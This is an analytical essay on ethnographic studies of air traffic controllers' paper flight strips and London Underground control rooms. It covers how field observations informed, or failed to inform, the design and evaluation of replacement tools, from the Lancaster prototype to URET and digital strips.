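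Controllers often used their hands and eyes for different things at the same time. Typically, a controller found a strip with one hand, looked down and began writing with the other, then looked up at the radar while finishing the note and reached for the phone with the free hand. A mouse and menu would probably have kept the writing hand and the eyes busy until the entry was complete. Controllers could also tell by touch roughly how many strips they had. Students watching the radar sometimes tried to push a fourteenth strip into a column that held thirteen, but qualified controllers never did.

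The strips also gave signals that no one intended. When people heard the printer, they got ready for a new aircraft. In a storm, when controllers had to reroute everyone, the board filled with a recognisable pattern of corrections. Controllers at Bordeaux, whose strips were yellow, talked about the board "getting yellow" when traffic was building.

Paper also kept working when other equipment didn't. Printers broke down fairly often in Paris, and controllers then wrote the strips by hand. They did the same for aeroplanes carrying parachutists, which file no regular flight plan and may circle for hours. Potthast describes a test that many controllers remember from the end of their training, in which the instructor switched off the radar screen without warning and the trainee had to manage with the strips. Colleagues on the same research project had heard of instructors who kept doing this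 to their former trainees, asking them where the aircraft were. Potthast interprets the exercise as teaching people to keep a certain distrust of the radar, a function that a specification would be very unlikely to include. The evidence is second-hand, though, and doesn't show how common the test was.

Strips also had faults, which designers need to know about. One student was too busy to place a strip, put it in his pocket, and spent several uncomfortable seconds wondering where it was. A tower controller told Mackay about a strip thrown to another controller, who did not immediately notice that it had fallen on the floor. These are anecdotes, and Mackay judged such incidents extremely rare. In each case the aircraft would still have been on the radar, which is a good reason to keep two separate pictures of the traffic. *Multiple Representations of Information*, another summary of the Lancaster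 work, concentrates on how controllers reconciled the two. Mackay suggests that routinely checking the radar and then the strips may be the most important thing controllers do. They did this whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. Several were suspicious of tools that would spare them the routine when they were busy, because they expected quiet periods to become more boring and their attention to slip.

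### Overhearing colleagues on the London Underground

All this could apply only to aviation, or only to paper. In *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) studied London Underground control rooms, which had no flight strips, at about the same time as the Lancaster group was studying air traffic.

AcaWiki's summary of the 1991 paper *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* describes the control room of the Bakerloo Line. The controller manages the gaps between trains and tries to keep them to a paper timetable. The divisional information assistant sits at the same desk and makes the announcements to passengers. Both can see a fixed line diagram, a long row of lights that shows where the trains are, and screens showing the platforms. The two jobs are formally separate, but the assistant can't tell passengers anything useful without knowing what the controller has just decided,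 and the controller is usually too busy to explain.

A suspect package at a station may mean clearing the platforms, emptying trains, closing part of the line and finding new work for the crews. Heath and colleagues point out that staff then have no time to keep telling each other what they are doing, so they listen in instead. A controller talking to a driver over the radio pronounces certain words clearly so that others in the room can pick them up. When controllers change the timetable, which staff call "reformation", they talk through the changes out loud, apparently to themselves. The assistant hears the muttered numbers and can start on an announcement almost immediately.

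Controllers and their assistants also watch for each other's mistakes. In one episode, a controller on the phone was not attending to a crisis on the railway line, so the assistant looked rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor to get the controller's attention. Speaking up might have interrupted the call or seemed like interference in the controller's job. The assistant could signal this way only because they both used the same diagram. Heath and Luff therefore warned against giving each person a separate display, even though it would look like an improvement if each job were considered alone.

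According to AcaWiki, overhearing alone isn't enough. To make sense of a muttered number, the assistant also has to know what has gone wrong since the morning and which trains the controller has already moved. Putting a microphone in the room and sending the sound to an assistant in another building would therefore preserve only part of what the controller and assistant have now.

The Underground study makes it much less likely that the air traffic findings are peculiar to one industry. It is weaker evidence about work outside control rooms, where people may not sit side by side. Martin thinks the accumulated studies are useful for comparison when analysing a new setting, but doesn't claim that they predict what will be found there.

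Doctors' notes are a helpful contrast, since a doctor mostly uses them alone with the patient. By 2000 nearly all British general practices had introduced a computer record meant largely to replace the paper card, but Heath and colleagues report that many doctors still used both. The computer record had most of the same headings as the card, but looking at how doctors wrote and read the cards suggested a reason to keep them. Small changes in how doctors had to enter a diagnosis could make it harder for the next doctor to get an overall impression of the illness, or to notice something a colleague was delicately hinting at. The wording and layout of the notes served an unlisted function, which a researcher who only filmed people's hands would have missed.

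### Three questions about each act

The studies suggest a procedure for examining other tools. The researcher goes through the notes and video and lists everything people physically do with the tool, including things that seem pointless. For each action, the researcher asks what the person learns or remembers by doing it, what colleagues can learn from seeing or hearing it, and what error somebody might catch as a result. The table answers these questions for some of the actions described above. Several entries, especially in the first column of answers, are interpretations that the researcher would need to check with the people concerned.

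| Act | What the person gains | What colleagues learn | Error somebody may catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a strip into its holder | Knows a flight is coming | A new aircraft is due | Wrong data on the strip |
| Touching each strip at takeover | Goes through the flights one by one | The relief is taking in the traffic | An aircraft the relief has overlooked |
| Pushing a strip out of line | A reminder to return to it | This flight needs attention | A conflict left unresolved |
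| Carrying a strip to another position | Knows the flight is now theirs | Who is responsible | A flight that nobody has taken on |
| Placing a strip in a colleague's view | Has passed the problem on | How urgent it is | A problem the colleague hasn't seen |
| Muttering timetable changes | Perhaps helps in keeping track | Which trains will change | An announcement that is out of date |

For some acts, every column will be empty. If a nurse copies a number from one form to another, nobody reads the second form, and the nurse says copying it doesn't help, then software can take over the copying without much loss. A researcher who never finds such an act is probably biased toward the old tool.

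Breakdowns are the best opportunity to check the answers. The student with the strip in his pocket shows what placing a strip normally achieves, because for a few seconds it hadn't been placed. When a printer fails, the details that controllers still write by hand are presumably the ones they can't do without. If an assistant is away and a controller loads the holders, researchers should count the errors that reach the board to see whether there are more than usual. They can't arrange these events, but they are likely to see a few over several weeks of fieldwork, and should stop other work to observe them.

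The answers describe what the present tool does, but they don't prove that a new tool has to do it the same way or use paper.

### Which safety claims were observed

The studies mix claims of very different strength, sometimes in the same sentence. Mackay and Potthast independently observed, in different countries, that controllers touch the strips when they take over, and anyone with access to a control room that uses paper could check this. The same is true of cocked-out strips, silent transfers of responsibility, and the planning controller's way of placing strips. The assistants' corrections in London and the glance on the Bakerloo Line go a little further, because they show people catching or trying to catch a mistake. But the studies don't report how often errors got past the assistants, or how often both people in the Underground control room missed the same problem, so they show that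 these checks sometimes work but not how much protection they give.

Claims about memory depend mostly on what controllers said and on what seems psychologically plausible. Paris controllers reported that they built a rich mental image of the traffic during a session, and Mackay reasonably treats the strips as part of that image, though nobody tested this. She also infers that anything that slows controllers down is likely to make them less safe. This is plausible for a busy sector, but in a quiet one a slower method might help controllers stay alert, and they said much the same about their routine checking.

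The broadest claim is that paper strips help to explain why air traffic control is so safe. Mackay writes that no fatalities in France had ever been attributed to civilian controllers; a mid-air collision in 1973 happened when military controllers had taken over during a civilian strike. This record is impressive but nearly useless for judging the strips, because the same controllers also had radar, long training, colleagues who stepped in without being asked, and a habit of sitting next to each other at night so that nobody fell asleep. Any of these could explain the record. Fatal accidents are so rare that removing one of several safeguards could increase the risk considerably and still leave the count at zero for years. The researchers also witnessed several near misses during their four months in Paris, while paper strips were in use.

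Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Mackay quotes a 1995 paper by Edwards and colleagues, who thought that removing the strips would free controllers from "time-consuming activities that do not enhance job performance". She acknowledges that the factors which make the paper system safe are "largely unmeasured and unnoticed", and Potthast, after describing many uses of paper, says that the observations don't show it to be irreplaceable. The fieldwork supports a more cautious argument. Strips have many uses that the people who wanted to replace them hadn't listed, and some of these uses plausibly prevent errors, so whoever removes the strips should have to show that the new system provides for these uses or can do without them. Keeping paper indefinitely wasn't obviously the safe choice either, since traffic was growing and the existing system had limited capacity.

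A simulator could settle part of the disagreement if it included the right situations. The project that took Potthast to Karlsruhe was supposed to prepare such a comparison between paper strips, digital strips and no strips at all, by simulating a single suite with its two working positions. Some of the partners objected that this would leave out the situations in which strips mattered most. The Karlsruhe controllers would have agreed, since they said that paper was particularly important when one person replaced another. A trial in which the same pair of controllers works steadily for an hour could correctly find no difference between paper and screen for that hour. To test strips fairly, the trial would also need a change of controller in heavy traffic, a sector that splits in two, and a radar screen that goes blank. The experimenters could then measure how long the incoming controller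 took to start work, how many aircraft he or she overlooked, and whether anybody was ever unsure who was responsible for which flight.

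## Turning field findings into requirements for a new tool

Knowing what flight strips do for controllers doesn't settle what to build in their place. The London assistants, for example, caught errors while loading strips into holders. An engineer could respond by keeping the assistants, programming the computer to check the data, or both, and the fieldwork is consistent with any of these. Sommerville and colleagues found that ethnography usually gave them constraints on a design, including things the system must not do. It could show that an activity mattered, but seldom how a computer should support it. The sociologists and software engineers at Lancaster had to work out together how to turn the findings into a design, and they knew of no earlier project that had used an ethnography to help build a system.

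### The Lancaster cycle

The ethnographer and the developers began by spending time in the control centre and reading the manuals. The developers then started on a general program for storing and displaying flight information that they could later use to generate particular screen designs. Meanwhile, the ethnographer kept observing and reported back to the developers, who learned how controllers worked. For about three months, information went only in that direction.

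In debriefing meetings, the developers questioned the ethnographer about what he had seen. They tended to pick out practices that would be especially hard to automate, and he usually had to observe more before he could answer. For instance, a programmer who hears that controllers reorder their strips needs to know whether a colleague may move them too. Once the general program was far enough along, the developers gave him specific questions to take back to the control room. His answers led to new questions for the next visit and to a prototype.

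The ethnographer tested the prototype first, standing in for a controller. Sommerville and colleagues had good reasons to expect this to work, because he had no position in the organisation to defend, had watched many different controllers work, and had more time than the controllers and probably more patience with designers who misunderstood the job. He found some minor problems and was better than the developers at explaining the prototype to the controllers, but major defects remained until real controllers tried the system. The team thought this was because some technical details of controlling can't be learned by watching. They called the experiment inconclusive, but it seems fairly clear that an ethnographer can save operators from wasting time on obvious mistakes, and that only operators can test a safety-critical tool.

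The cycle is expensive, and researchers disagreed about how to reduce the cost. Goguen and Linde proposed a preliminary study to find the problem areas, followed by ethnography only in those areas. Sommerville and colleagues preferred to start with ethnography and use conventional structured analysis later for the details, because a structured method used first would probably miss the areas where ethnography had most to offer. If they are right, Goguen and Linde's approach saves money mainly because it leaves out the problems that justified the fieldwork.

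### Four questions without clean answers

The engineers wanted the sociologists to identify from their observations which features of the paper system were unimportant and could be dropped from the new one, and which activities mattered only because controllers had no automation. They also wanted to know which activities the new system had to copy exactly and which it could support in a different way.

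The sociologists found this very difficult. They argued that the system worked because its activities fitted together, while the questions treated each activity separately. For example, controllers phone other sectors partly to pass on changes to a strip, which a shared database could do instead. But they may also use the call to negotiate the height at which an aircraft will cross the boundary. An engineer who classes the call only as a substitute for automation, or only as something the new system has to support, will get the design wrong.

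Sommerville and colleagues agreed that the whole was more than the sum of its parts, but they couldn't build a computer system without deciding what to leave out. By their account, the sociologists eventually accepted that they "cannot opt out of making judgements" about the work they study, though Sommerville and colleagues acknowledge that the sociologists might have told the story differently. The engineers and sociologists also had trouble with each other's vocabulary. When the engineers wrote a mathematical specification of an aircraft and said it defined the "semantics", the sociologists objected that meaning depends on who is looking and in what circumstances. It took both groups some time to realise they were using the word in different senses.

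Operators disagree too much to settle by vote which features a new tool must copy. Controllers in the London study liked to say that if you asked twelve of them for an opinion, you would get thirteen answers. Randall and Rouncefield also report that managers and controllers had conflicting ideas about what future technology would be suitable, and that no group was very confident about where air traffic control was heading. Whether a feature must be copied therefore depends partly on whose idea of the future the designers accept, and managers usually have more say than controllers.

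### What the engineers decided

The Lancaster prototype went against two pieces of advice that interface designers generally followed at the time. The advice was that computers should take over repetitive tasks, such as sorting records and keeping them in order, and that users should be able to adapt the display to their own preferences.

The controller had to move each new strip into its place on the display, and the computer only made room for it. The fieldwork had suggested that placing a strip makes the controller pay attention to it and to related strips nearby. If the computer placed the strips, controllers would have to search the display for what had changed, and people easily miss small changes. This was the clearest break with the rule about repetitive tasks, since sorting strips by time or height is trivial for a computer.

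The first version of the prototype, from 1992, also had a compromise for strips already on the display. The usual rule made the computer responsible for keeping them in order whenever new information arrived. In the prototype, the computer could keep the strips in order, but it stopped as soon as the controller reordered them. Controllers rearrange strips as they make decisions, so a program that kept restoring the standard order would undo part of their work.

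The 1992 version didn't assign a default colour to a strip either, although a computer could easily have done so. In the control room, the assistants chose a coloured holder for each strip according to the aircraft's heading. While doing this, they caught errors such as a familiar flight number going to the wrong airport and an arrival time that didn't fit the type of aircraft. The design broke the rule about repetitive work and left the colour to a person so that someone would still read the strip.

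By 1994 the engineers had changed their minds about colour, and the computer gave each strip a coloured border according to its heading. It also checked the flight data for inconsistencies, but an assistant still had to hand the strip to a controller. The engineers had stopped treating the assistants' check as something the new tool must copy and now treated it as something the tool could do differently. That is reasonable for errors somebody can specify in advance, such as an impossible arrival time, but riskier for errors nobody has thought of, because an assistant can hand over a strip without reading it. Sommerville and colleagues don't report how many errors people caught under either arrangement.

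The prototype also allowed almost no personal tailoring, so that controllers could easily read each other's displays. A chief controller would walk around the suite, look at the boards and help junior colleagues who seemed to be in difficulty, and even slight differences between displays would make this harder. Controllers could only switch between full-sized and summarised strips, an option included because screen space was limited. Fisher and Girgensohn had advised otherwise, calling tailoring "not a luxury, but a necessity" for some systems. Air traffic control seemed to be one of them, because controllers have individual styles. The argument against tailoring applies only to what colleagues need to read, so it doesn't rule out adjusting something that only one controller uses, such as the height of a chair.

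Sommerville and colleagues also drew a more general requirement from the fieldwork, that the system shouldn't hide information behind the interface. Controllers judged any automation by its effect on safety and wanted to be able to check it themselves, so the researchers concluded that they would reject automatic checks they couldn't verify. A conflict warning, for example, would need to show the heights and headings used in the prediction.

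Controllers reacted positively to the prototype, and the engineers also worked with them to try out designs that combined strips and radar on one display. But because the prototype wasn't connected to a radar simulator, the controllers could say whether the display made sense to them but not whether they could handle a busy sector with it.

### Paper strips that a computer can read

The engineers in London had assumed that paper strips would move onto a screen. In *Reinventing the Familiar*, Mackay, Fayard and colleagues (1998) proposed keeping the paper and giving the computer ways to read it and respond. Many controllers on the Paris team were computer enthusiasts, so the researchers didn't believe that controllers rejected electronic strips because they disliked technology in general. Designers think mostly about the functions a system will add, while controllers also have to consider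 the ones they will lose. With augmented paper, controllers could change their habits gradually and, presumably, would still have the strips if the computer failed.

After the four months of fieldwork, controllers and researchers spent nine months designing together. They acted out ideas with cardboard models. Sometimes a researcher watched someone use real strips and projected the feedback that a finished system might give. They filmed these sessions to compare ideas as the prototypes changed.

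The most useful finding was that controllers write for different readers. When controllers circle a destination as a reminder to themselves, the computer can ignore the mark. When the mark is for a colleague, the computer only has to transmit a picture of it. The computer has to interpret only the few marks that another program needs, and their position on the strip helps, since a number in a particular box might have only five or six possible values. This made the technical problem much smaller and respected the controllers' refusal to write anything solely for the system.

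In one prototype, a graphics tablet under the paper recorded what the controller wrote. The strip holders contained resistors, and a board measured the resistance to locate each strip. Tapping a strip made the aircraft change colour on the radar. One controller suggested highlighting the route as well, but others feared that students would then stop memorising routes. In the next version, one tap showed the aircraft and two showed the route.

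Another function was meant to replace some of the phone calls between sectors, because the phone rings just as loudly for a trivial question as for an urgent one. A controller wrote a proposed transfer height on a strip, and the handwriting appeared on the next sector's copy. In one version it started as a tiny image and gradually grew, so that a busy colleague could leave it for a while. This imitated the way a planning controller moves a strip towards a radar controller's attention. Controllers liked functions that reduced annoyances such as the ringing phone, and tended to reject anything that took several steps. Visitors and managers liked the option to correct flight plans directly from the strip, but controllers generally found it too complicated.

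By the last workshop, Mackay and colleagues had connected the most developed prototype to a simulation of real traffic, which the Lancaster engineers had not done. Controllers could choose which pen marks would trigger which functions, with the aim of agreeing on a common set later. The project had not reached live traffic when the paper came out, and the paper reports what controllers liked and disliked, not their errors or workload. It shows that adding automation while keeping paper was technically possible, but not that controllers would work more safely with augmented strips than with a good electronic display.

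### The dispute over implications for design

John Hughes, Dave Randall and Dan Shapiro presented the sociologists' side in a 1992 conference paper, *Faltering from Ethnography to Design*. In their view, as explained in a newsletter issue that also summarises the engineers' paper, 1992's *Faltering from ethnography to design* (2020), the strip system was reliable because it made controllers do so much work. Controllers compensated for its deficiencies by constantly checking strips and each other, so efficiency measures that removed this work could make the system less safe. A designer can't learn this from a list of features, because the reliability comes from how people use the strips, not from the strips alone. A companion article, *From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992), also discusses the limits of using an ethnographer as a "bridge" between users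 and designers, and the conflicts of interest that come with technical change.

Over the next decade, ethnography became common in research on human-computer interaction, and papers reporting it usually ended with a section of "implications for design". *Implications for Design* (Dourish, 2006) argued that this section was the wrong test of a study's value. Reviewers would complain that a paper was interesting but that they couldn't see its implications. Dourish thought they were treating ethnographers as collectors of facts and overlooking the analysis that connected those facts. He also argued that the demand for implications made ethnographers serve designers, who decided which findings counted. And it rested on the assumption that the gap between a design and its use was a fault that designers should fix, whereas Dourish considers it normal for people to adapt technology as they make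 it part of their lives.

Dourish had nothing against design recommendations as such, and cited the Lancaster air traffic work as a successful combination of ethnography and design. Some readers nevertheless took him to mean that ethnography was of no use to designers. In *Responsibilities and Implications* (Dourish, 2007), he replied that he thought more ethnography was relevant to design than they supposed, including studies that never mention technology. He pointed out that lists of recommendations go out of date quickly, and that ethnographers and designers share the responsibility for connecting fieldwork to design.

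Engineers working to a deadline can fairly expect the findings of a study their project has paid for to change decisions about the tool. Much of the disagreement over this demand disappears if those decisions include choosing not to build something. Dourish says that this is sometimes the best result a study can have, and Sommerville and colleagues counted "negative requirements" among the main products of their fieldwork.

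Field findings can shape a tool's requirements only while somebody can still change them. In the talk *Of Ethnography, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, Hughes recalls a study of HOLMES, a police computer system for managing large investigations. The early version had many problems, but it had cost £8 million and so could not "fail". Designers in industry rarely control the requirements, since marketing departments and senior managers also have a say and often change their minds halfway through. A finding that arrives after the contract has been signed may change nothing, even if it is correct and important. Hughes thought ethnographers should ideally be involved from the start, but expected that they usually wouldn't be.

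The remaining disagreement is about findings that affect how designers think without leading to any particular choice. Dourish cites Kjeld Schmidt's claim that the most influential workplace studies were those not tied to a specific design project. The London study contains both kinds of finding. Its detail about how far ahead the printer produced the strips was useful to someone designing for that control room in 1992 but is of little use now. Its finding that people notice an item because they have to place it themselves could matter to anyone designing a screen that sorts alerts for nurses. But that finding is untested, and a nurse's alerts may not work like strips. A designer who borrows such an idea should treat it as a reason to study the new setting, and the engineer is entitled to ask what the designer found there.

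### Did fieldwork improve a tool in service?

The evaluations of the Lancaster prototype and the augmented strips did not involve live traffic, so they can't answer this question. Better evidence comes from the Traffic Management Advisor, an American decision aid that schedules aircraft arriving at busy airports. Its users are traffic managers, who don't speak to pilots but decide how to spread out arrivals to stay within an airport's capacity. They can override the schedule by reordering aircraft or making room for more.

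Sanford, Harwood and colleagues (1993), in *Center/TRACON Automation System*, describe how NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration tested the system in Denver while it was still in development. One traffic manager made decisions with the new tool alongside a colleague who managed the actual traffic with the old system. One observer questioned the first manager, while another quietly watched the second. After each rush, the observers checked their interpretations with the traffic managers. Users could also send requests by email or fax. A board of developers, human factors engineers, testers and managers decided which changes to make, and new software reached the field sites almost every month.

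Harwood and Sanford describe three such field findings in *Evaluation in Context*. In a survey, traffic managers approved of a feature that had to be reset by hand, but during a real rush they were too busy to reset it and had to estimate the correct value. Another feature took several steps to reach information that they needed immediately. The developers learned that the feature was unsuitable and that immediate access to information for that decision had to be a requirement. In the third case, a crowded display caused traffic managers to overlook data and make seemingly less efficient decisions. The traffic managers confirmed this explanation, and the developers fixed the display.

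Traffic managers took satisfaction in sharing delays fairly between aircraft and facilities, but the information they needed for this was hard to extract from one of the tool's displays, so they used that display less. For one decision, some managers still looked at individual aircraft, while others used the tool's picture of total demand. Both methods worked equally well, so the requirements had to cover the information needed for each. More than half of the messages between the Denver centre and the radar facility nearer the airport contained information that both could now see on the tool. Harwood and Sanford suggest that some of these calls could be dropped, but somebody should first find out what else people learn from them, as with the calls between London sectors.

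Harwood and Sanford drew on ethnographic methods and cited the Lancaster work, and their findings led directly to changes in the software. Their study was not a pure ethnography, since the team used surveys and ratings as well as hundreds of hours of observation, and the tool already existed when the Denver assessments began.

The tool then went into service. *Design and Operational Evaluation of the Traffic Management Advisor* (Swenson, Hoang and colleagues, 1997) describes its evaluation at the Fort Worth centre. Staff there kept using the prototype afterwards while developers prepared the full version. According to the abstract of a later NASA report, *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor Operational Field Test Results*, scheduling arrivals by time brought significant benefits for delays and the number of aircraft landed, though only nine airports used it at that point. Aviation Today's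 *FAA Deploys Next Generation Time Based Air Traffic System* (2013) reported that the FAA had started deploying a successor at all 20 American en-route centres.

The Denver work is good evidence that observation found and helped to fix faults in a tool that people went on to use, but much weaker evidence that observation caused the shorter delays. The scheduling method may account for most of the benefit, and developers had also spent thousands of hours refining the wider system with controllers in laboratory simulations. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same traffic through versions of the tool with and without the changes that came from the field, and see whether traffic managers made different decisions.

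## Going back after the new tool is installed

Controllers at Maastricht had stopped looking at their electronic strips after the display went into service. When Mackay asked why, they explained that the strips arranged themselves automatically, "making them useless". The Lancaster engineers had expected this kind of trouble, so they had made controllers place each new strip by hand.

The Maastricht controllers could work without paper strips because their traffic was simple. Each working position handled at most three sectors, with one-way traffic and a single crossing point in each. Aircraft stayed for two to five minutes, and in 80% of conversations controllers were greeting an aircraft or handing it on to the next sector. They could mostly react to what they saw on the radar. A position in Paris could cover up to 11 sectors, with two-way traffic and as many as a dozen crossing points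 in each, and aircraft stayed for an average of 25 minutes or more. Maastricht therefore shows that controllers can do without paper strips where there is little to plan, but it offers little guidance for Paris. Mackay also had the impression that the Maastricht controllers were working harder than the Parisians, because two people were always busy there even when traffic was slow.

Managers at the Amsterdam approach centre had brought in new technology partly to reduce the use of paper. Contrary to what the host believed, 80% of the used strips had writing on them. Mackay also found handwritten notes on the desks and sticky notes on the radar, which a count of printed strips would have missed. She asked whether it was safer to have controllers write on strips in a standard way or to let them invent their own systems. A relief controller can read a standard mark at a glance, but may not understand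 a sticky note or even see it.

Mackay saw both centres only after the change, so she couldn't compare their notes with earlier ones. A planned return visit is better. Researchers study the work before a tool arrives, go back once it is in service, and compare what operators do with what the designers intended and what the researchers predicted.

### A conflict tool that became a list

The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) is an American decision aid for en-route controllers. It checks for conflicts 12 to 16 minutes ahead, and controllers can use it to test whether a pilot's requested route would cause one. Its electronic list of aircraft replaces paper strips. MITRE, the research organisation that developed the tool with the FAA, installed a prototype in the Indianapolis and Memphis centres in 1996 and 1997. The production version was operating in six centres by April 2002.

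Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, compared the tool's intended and actual use, beginning with interviews of 21 people at the FAA about its design. The intended use had changed over time. The designers started with automation that needed little human intervention and ended with an interactive aid for the planning controller. They also abandoned electronic strips, then partly restored them after controllers tried the system. Researchers who ask what a tool is for should therefore also ask when people decided on that purpose.

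In 2004 the team visited four centres and observed 18 sectors and 192 controllers for more than 48 hours. Traffic ranged from 12 to 68 aircraft an hour.

| Part of the tool | Intended use | Use observed in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | Early warning of conflicts | Controllers examined 8 alerts, though the tool gave 8 to 24 an hour |
| Route evaluation | Testing pilots' requests | 24 unprompted uses, none by a controller working alone |
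| Aircraft list | A secondary function | The main use of the tool |
| Staffing | An aid for the second controller | More sectors with only one controller, and in heavier traffic, than the observers expected |

At that rate the tool would have produced between 400 and 1,150 alerts during the visits, so controllers examined at most about 2% of them. The count covers only alerts that they opened and checked with the route tool, so it leaves out any that they glanced at and dismissed. Even so, the figure is very low for a function that was supposed to be central.

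Corker and colleagues conclude that controllers used the alerts least when they most needed help. The controllers blamed false alarms. When traffic is heavy, they briefly turn more aircraft off their planned routes and make fewer updates to the main computer, so the tool warns of conflicts they already intend to prevent. The Paris fieldwork had pointed to this difficulty, since controllers there also recorded least when traffic was most complex.

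The aircraft list had the same fault as the Maastricht strips. Keeping it in order by hand took more effort as traffic grew. If the computer kept it in order, a flight might move while the controller was looking at the radar, and the controller then had to search for it. Just over half of the users avoided this by sorting flights by call sign, and only 9% sorted by hand. Sorting by call sign makes a flight easier to find, but it groups each airline's flights together, which makes them easier to confuse.

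The team had also read the centres' reports of operational errors, in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow. They found no systematic rise or fall in these errors as the tool came in. In the 50 or so reports that listed the tool as a source of the error, the most common problem was finding something on the display. This evidence is rough, because Corker and colleagues give the share of such errors as 40, 46 and 48% in different places, and the totals in their table don't add up. The controllers' union had also negotiated limited immunity for errors while the tool was being introduced, which gave controllers some reason to mention it. The reports are more believable, though, because the team saw in the control room how the list made flights hard to find.

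Researchers discovered one hazard only by watching controllers work. Radar controllers could enter changes to an aircraft's height, speed or heading in the computer from their own screens. Three times, an observer saw a controller enter a change without telling the pilot. The screen made the job look finished, and the planning controller couldn't easily see the entry. A controller can also write on a paper strip and forget to call the pilot, but a colleague can see the writing.

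The list also changed staffing. It took less work than paper strips, so one controller could run a sector alone for longer. The second controller was meant to use the tool to evaluate routes, and the observers never saw a controller working alone do this. A researcher who looked only at the screen might have blamed the route function's design, when in fact nobody had time to use it.

### Taking the strips away in a simulator

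Experimenters can take away a controller's strips to see what happens, which field observers can't do. *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study* (Koenig, 1996) describes an experiment by the FAA's medical institute and the University of Oklahoma. Twenty controllers from the Atlanta centre each handled two simulated 25-minute periods of traffic in a high-altitude sector, one with strips and one without. They had a notepad in the period without strips. Each period had 22 or 23 flights and nine requests from pilots.

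The controllers made up for the missing strips mainly by calling up flight plans on the screen, an average of 22.4 times compared with 5.8 with strips. They also watched the radar for longer, 19 minutes instead of 14, and took 35 seconds to grant a pilot's request instead of 24. An expert who watched them found no significant difference in performance, and the controllers reported no significant difference in workload. Eleven of the 20 preferred the notepad.

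This is good evidence that controllers can cope without strips, at least for 25 minutes in that kind of sector. It is weaker evidence that removing strips is safe. The expert used a form with three grades and marked 19 of the 20 controllers satisfactory for separation under both conditions, so the test could hardly have detected a small loss of safety. The form's items on relief briefings and equipment failures didn't apply, because the simulation had neither. Those were the situations in which the controllers at Karlsruhe had said they most needed paper. The notepad also means that the experiment compared strips with another kind of paper, as an accidental comparison at Maastricht would have done.

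According to Koenig, an earlier study from 1993 is harder to reconcile with the ethnographers' view that writing helps controllers remember. Controllers who had strips but didn't have to mark them tended to answer requests sooner, granted more of them, and seemed better at anticipating what they would have to do. But they were instructors working in a fictitious airspace, so they weren't giving up habits tied to traffic they knew well.

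A later experiment found a limit to these results. The FAA had dropped electronic strips from its plans for new consoles, and full-sized paper strips would have covered part of the equipment. Durso, Truitt and colleagues (1998), in *Reduced Flight Progress Strips in En Route ATC Mixed Environments*, therefore tested a smaller strip with less information. Twenty pairs of controllers at the Minneapolis centre worked two simulated 50-minute periods in sectors where radar didn't cover all the traffic. Experts judged that, with the smaller strips, the controllers handled flights outside radar cover worse, but not flights on radar. This makes sense, since the strip is the main record of where an aircraft is when radar doesn't cover it.

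The controllers didn't rate their own performance as any worse, which Durso and colleagues suggest may be why they did little to compensate. Controllers in Atlanta knew that their strips were gone and looked for the information elsewhere, whereas those in Minneapolis had a slightly worse version of their usual tool, and only the radar controllers reported more work and frustration. Operators who say on a return visit that they do the job as well as before may therefore be honestly mistaken.

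Simulators can't show how often controllers use strips on an ordinary day. In *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004) made the first quantitative observations of strip use in live operations. Use was similar across many situations, but some kinds of use depended on the sector's altitude, the number of staff, or how the two controllers shared their work. These observations partly fill a gap in Mackay's study, whose coding couldn't give a reliable figure for how often a practice occurred. Durso and colleagues recommend that designers decide what to change based on how often controllers use a function and how important it is. Importance has to count for a lot, because a controller may need a strip during a radar failure only once in several years.

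### What digital strips changed

Berndtsson and Normark (1999) were less pessimistic about replacing paper than some other field researchers. In *The Coordinative Functions of Flight Strips*, they studied the Copenhagen centre, where controllers coordinated their work through a flight plan database, paper strips and closed-circuit television. They predicted that further computerisation could succeed if it preserved the ways the existing system helped people coordinate. This is harder to refute than a plain prediction of failure, since anyone can explain a failed system by saying that it didn't preserve enough. Designers could still use the prediction to decide what to preserve.

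By 2020, digital strips had replaced paper ones in European centres that control lower airspace. Earlier ethnographers had expected a radical change in working practices, but Stephan Huber, Johanna Gramlich and Tobias Grundgeiger knew of no study that had gone back to check. They used contextual inquiry, observing people at work and questioning them about it, and compared their findings with two decades of published studies. Their abstract appears in the University of Würzburg's *PsyErgo auf der ACM CSCW 2020* (2020).

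Controllers documented their instructions faster with digital strips, contrary to the Paris controllers' fear that entering data in a computer would slow them down. But the radio was still as much of a burden when the frequency was busy, since recording instructions faster doesn't shorten conversations with pilots. Controllers also still picked up information from the radio that nobody had put into words. They combined it with cues from several displays, and sometimes made decisions that went beyond the standard protocol. In Columbia News, Vaughan gives an American example of information that neither a paper nor a digital strip would show. A trainer tells a trainee to listen to how a pilot has just spoken, because it shows that the pilot won't be able to do what the controller asked.

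Huber and colleagues also distinguish "standard advocates" from "tinkerers" among the controllers, and recommend considering individualised workspaces. The Lancaster engineers had allowed almost no personal adjustment so that colleagues could read each other's displays. Both approaches could be right for different parts of the workspace, but a designer who wants to individualise a display should first find out who else needs to read it.

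Differences between a digital centre in the late 2010s and a paper centre in the 1990s are hard to interpret, because they could be due to the strips, the country, the traffic or the training. Similarities are easier to interpret. If controllers with very different equipment still rely on unspoken cues from the radio, the equipment probably isn't the reason.

In 2017, the air traffic company NATS was replacing paper strips in its London Terminal Control room with a digital system called EXCDS. NATS's *Replacing paper strips with digital* (2017) describes handling the strips as a habit so ingrained that it affects controllers' fine motor movements as well as their thinking. The company expected fewer phone calls to be one of the main benefits, because controllers could coordinate electronically. But it recognised that the screen would have to make clear to everyone what controllers had and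 hadn't agreed, and that the whole room would have to standardise its coordination procedures. The Lancaster sociologists had raised similar concerns about calls between sectors. Controllers and assistants took part in the design, and NATS tested the system in simulators and planned to keep working with its users after it went live. NATS wrote this account during its own transition, so it is evidence of what the company took seriously. A return visit would have to establish whether calls decreased and what else was lost with them.

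Lamoureux, Kramer and Dulude (2024) observed and interviewed eight controllers at four Canadian units. One unit controls the North Atlantic, where controllers used to plan from strips because they couldn't see most of the aircraft. Satellites now provide surveillance, controllers can exchange text messages with pilots, and the computer works out which separation standard applies. Controllers used to look at the strips first and then the display, but now give more of their attention to the display. They now handle far more aircraft, and spend less time planning ahead and more time checking information about the near future.

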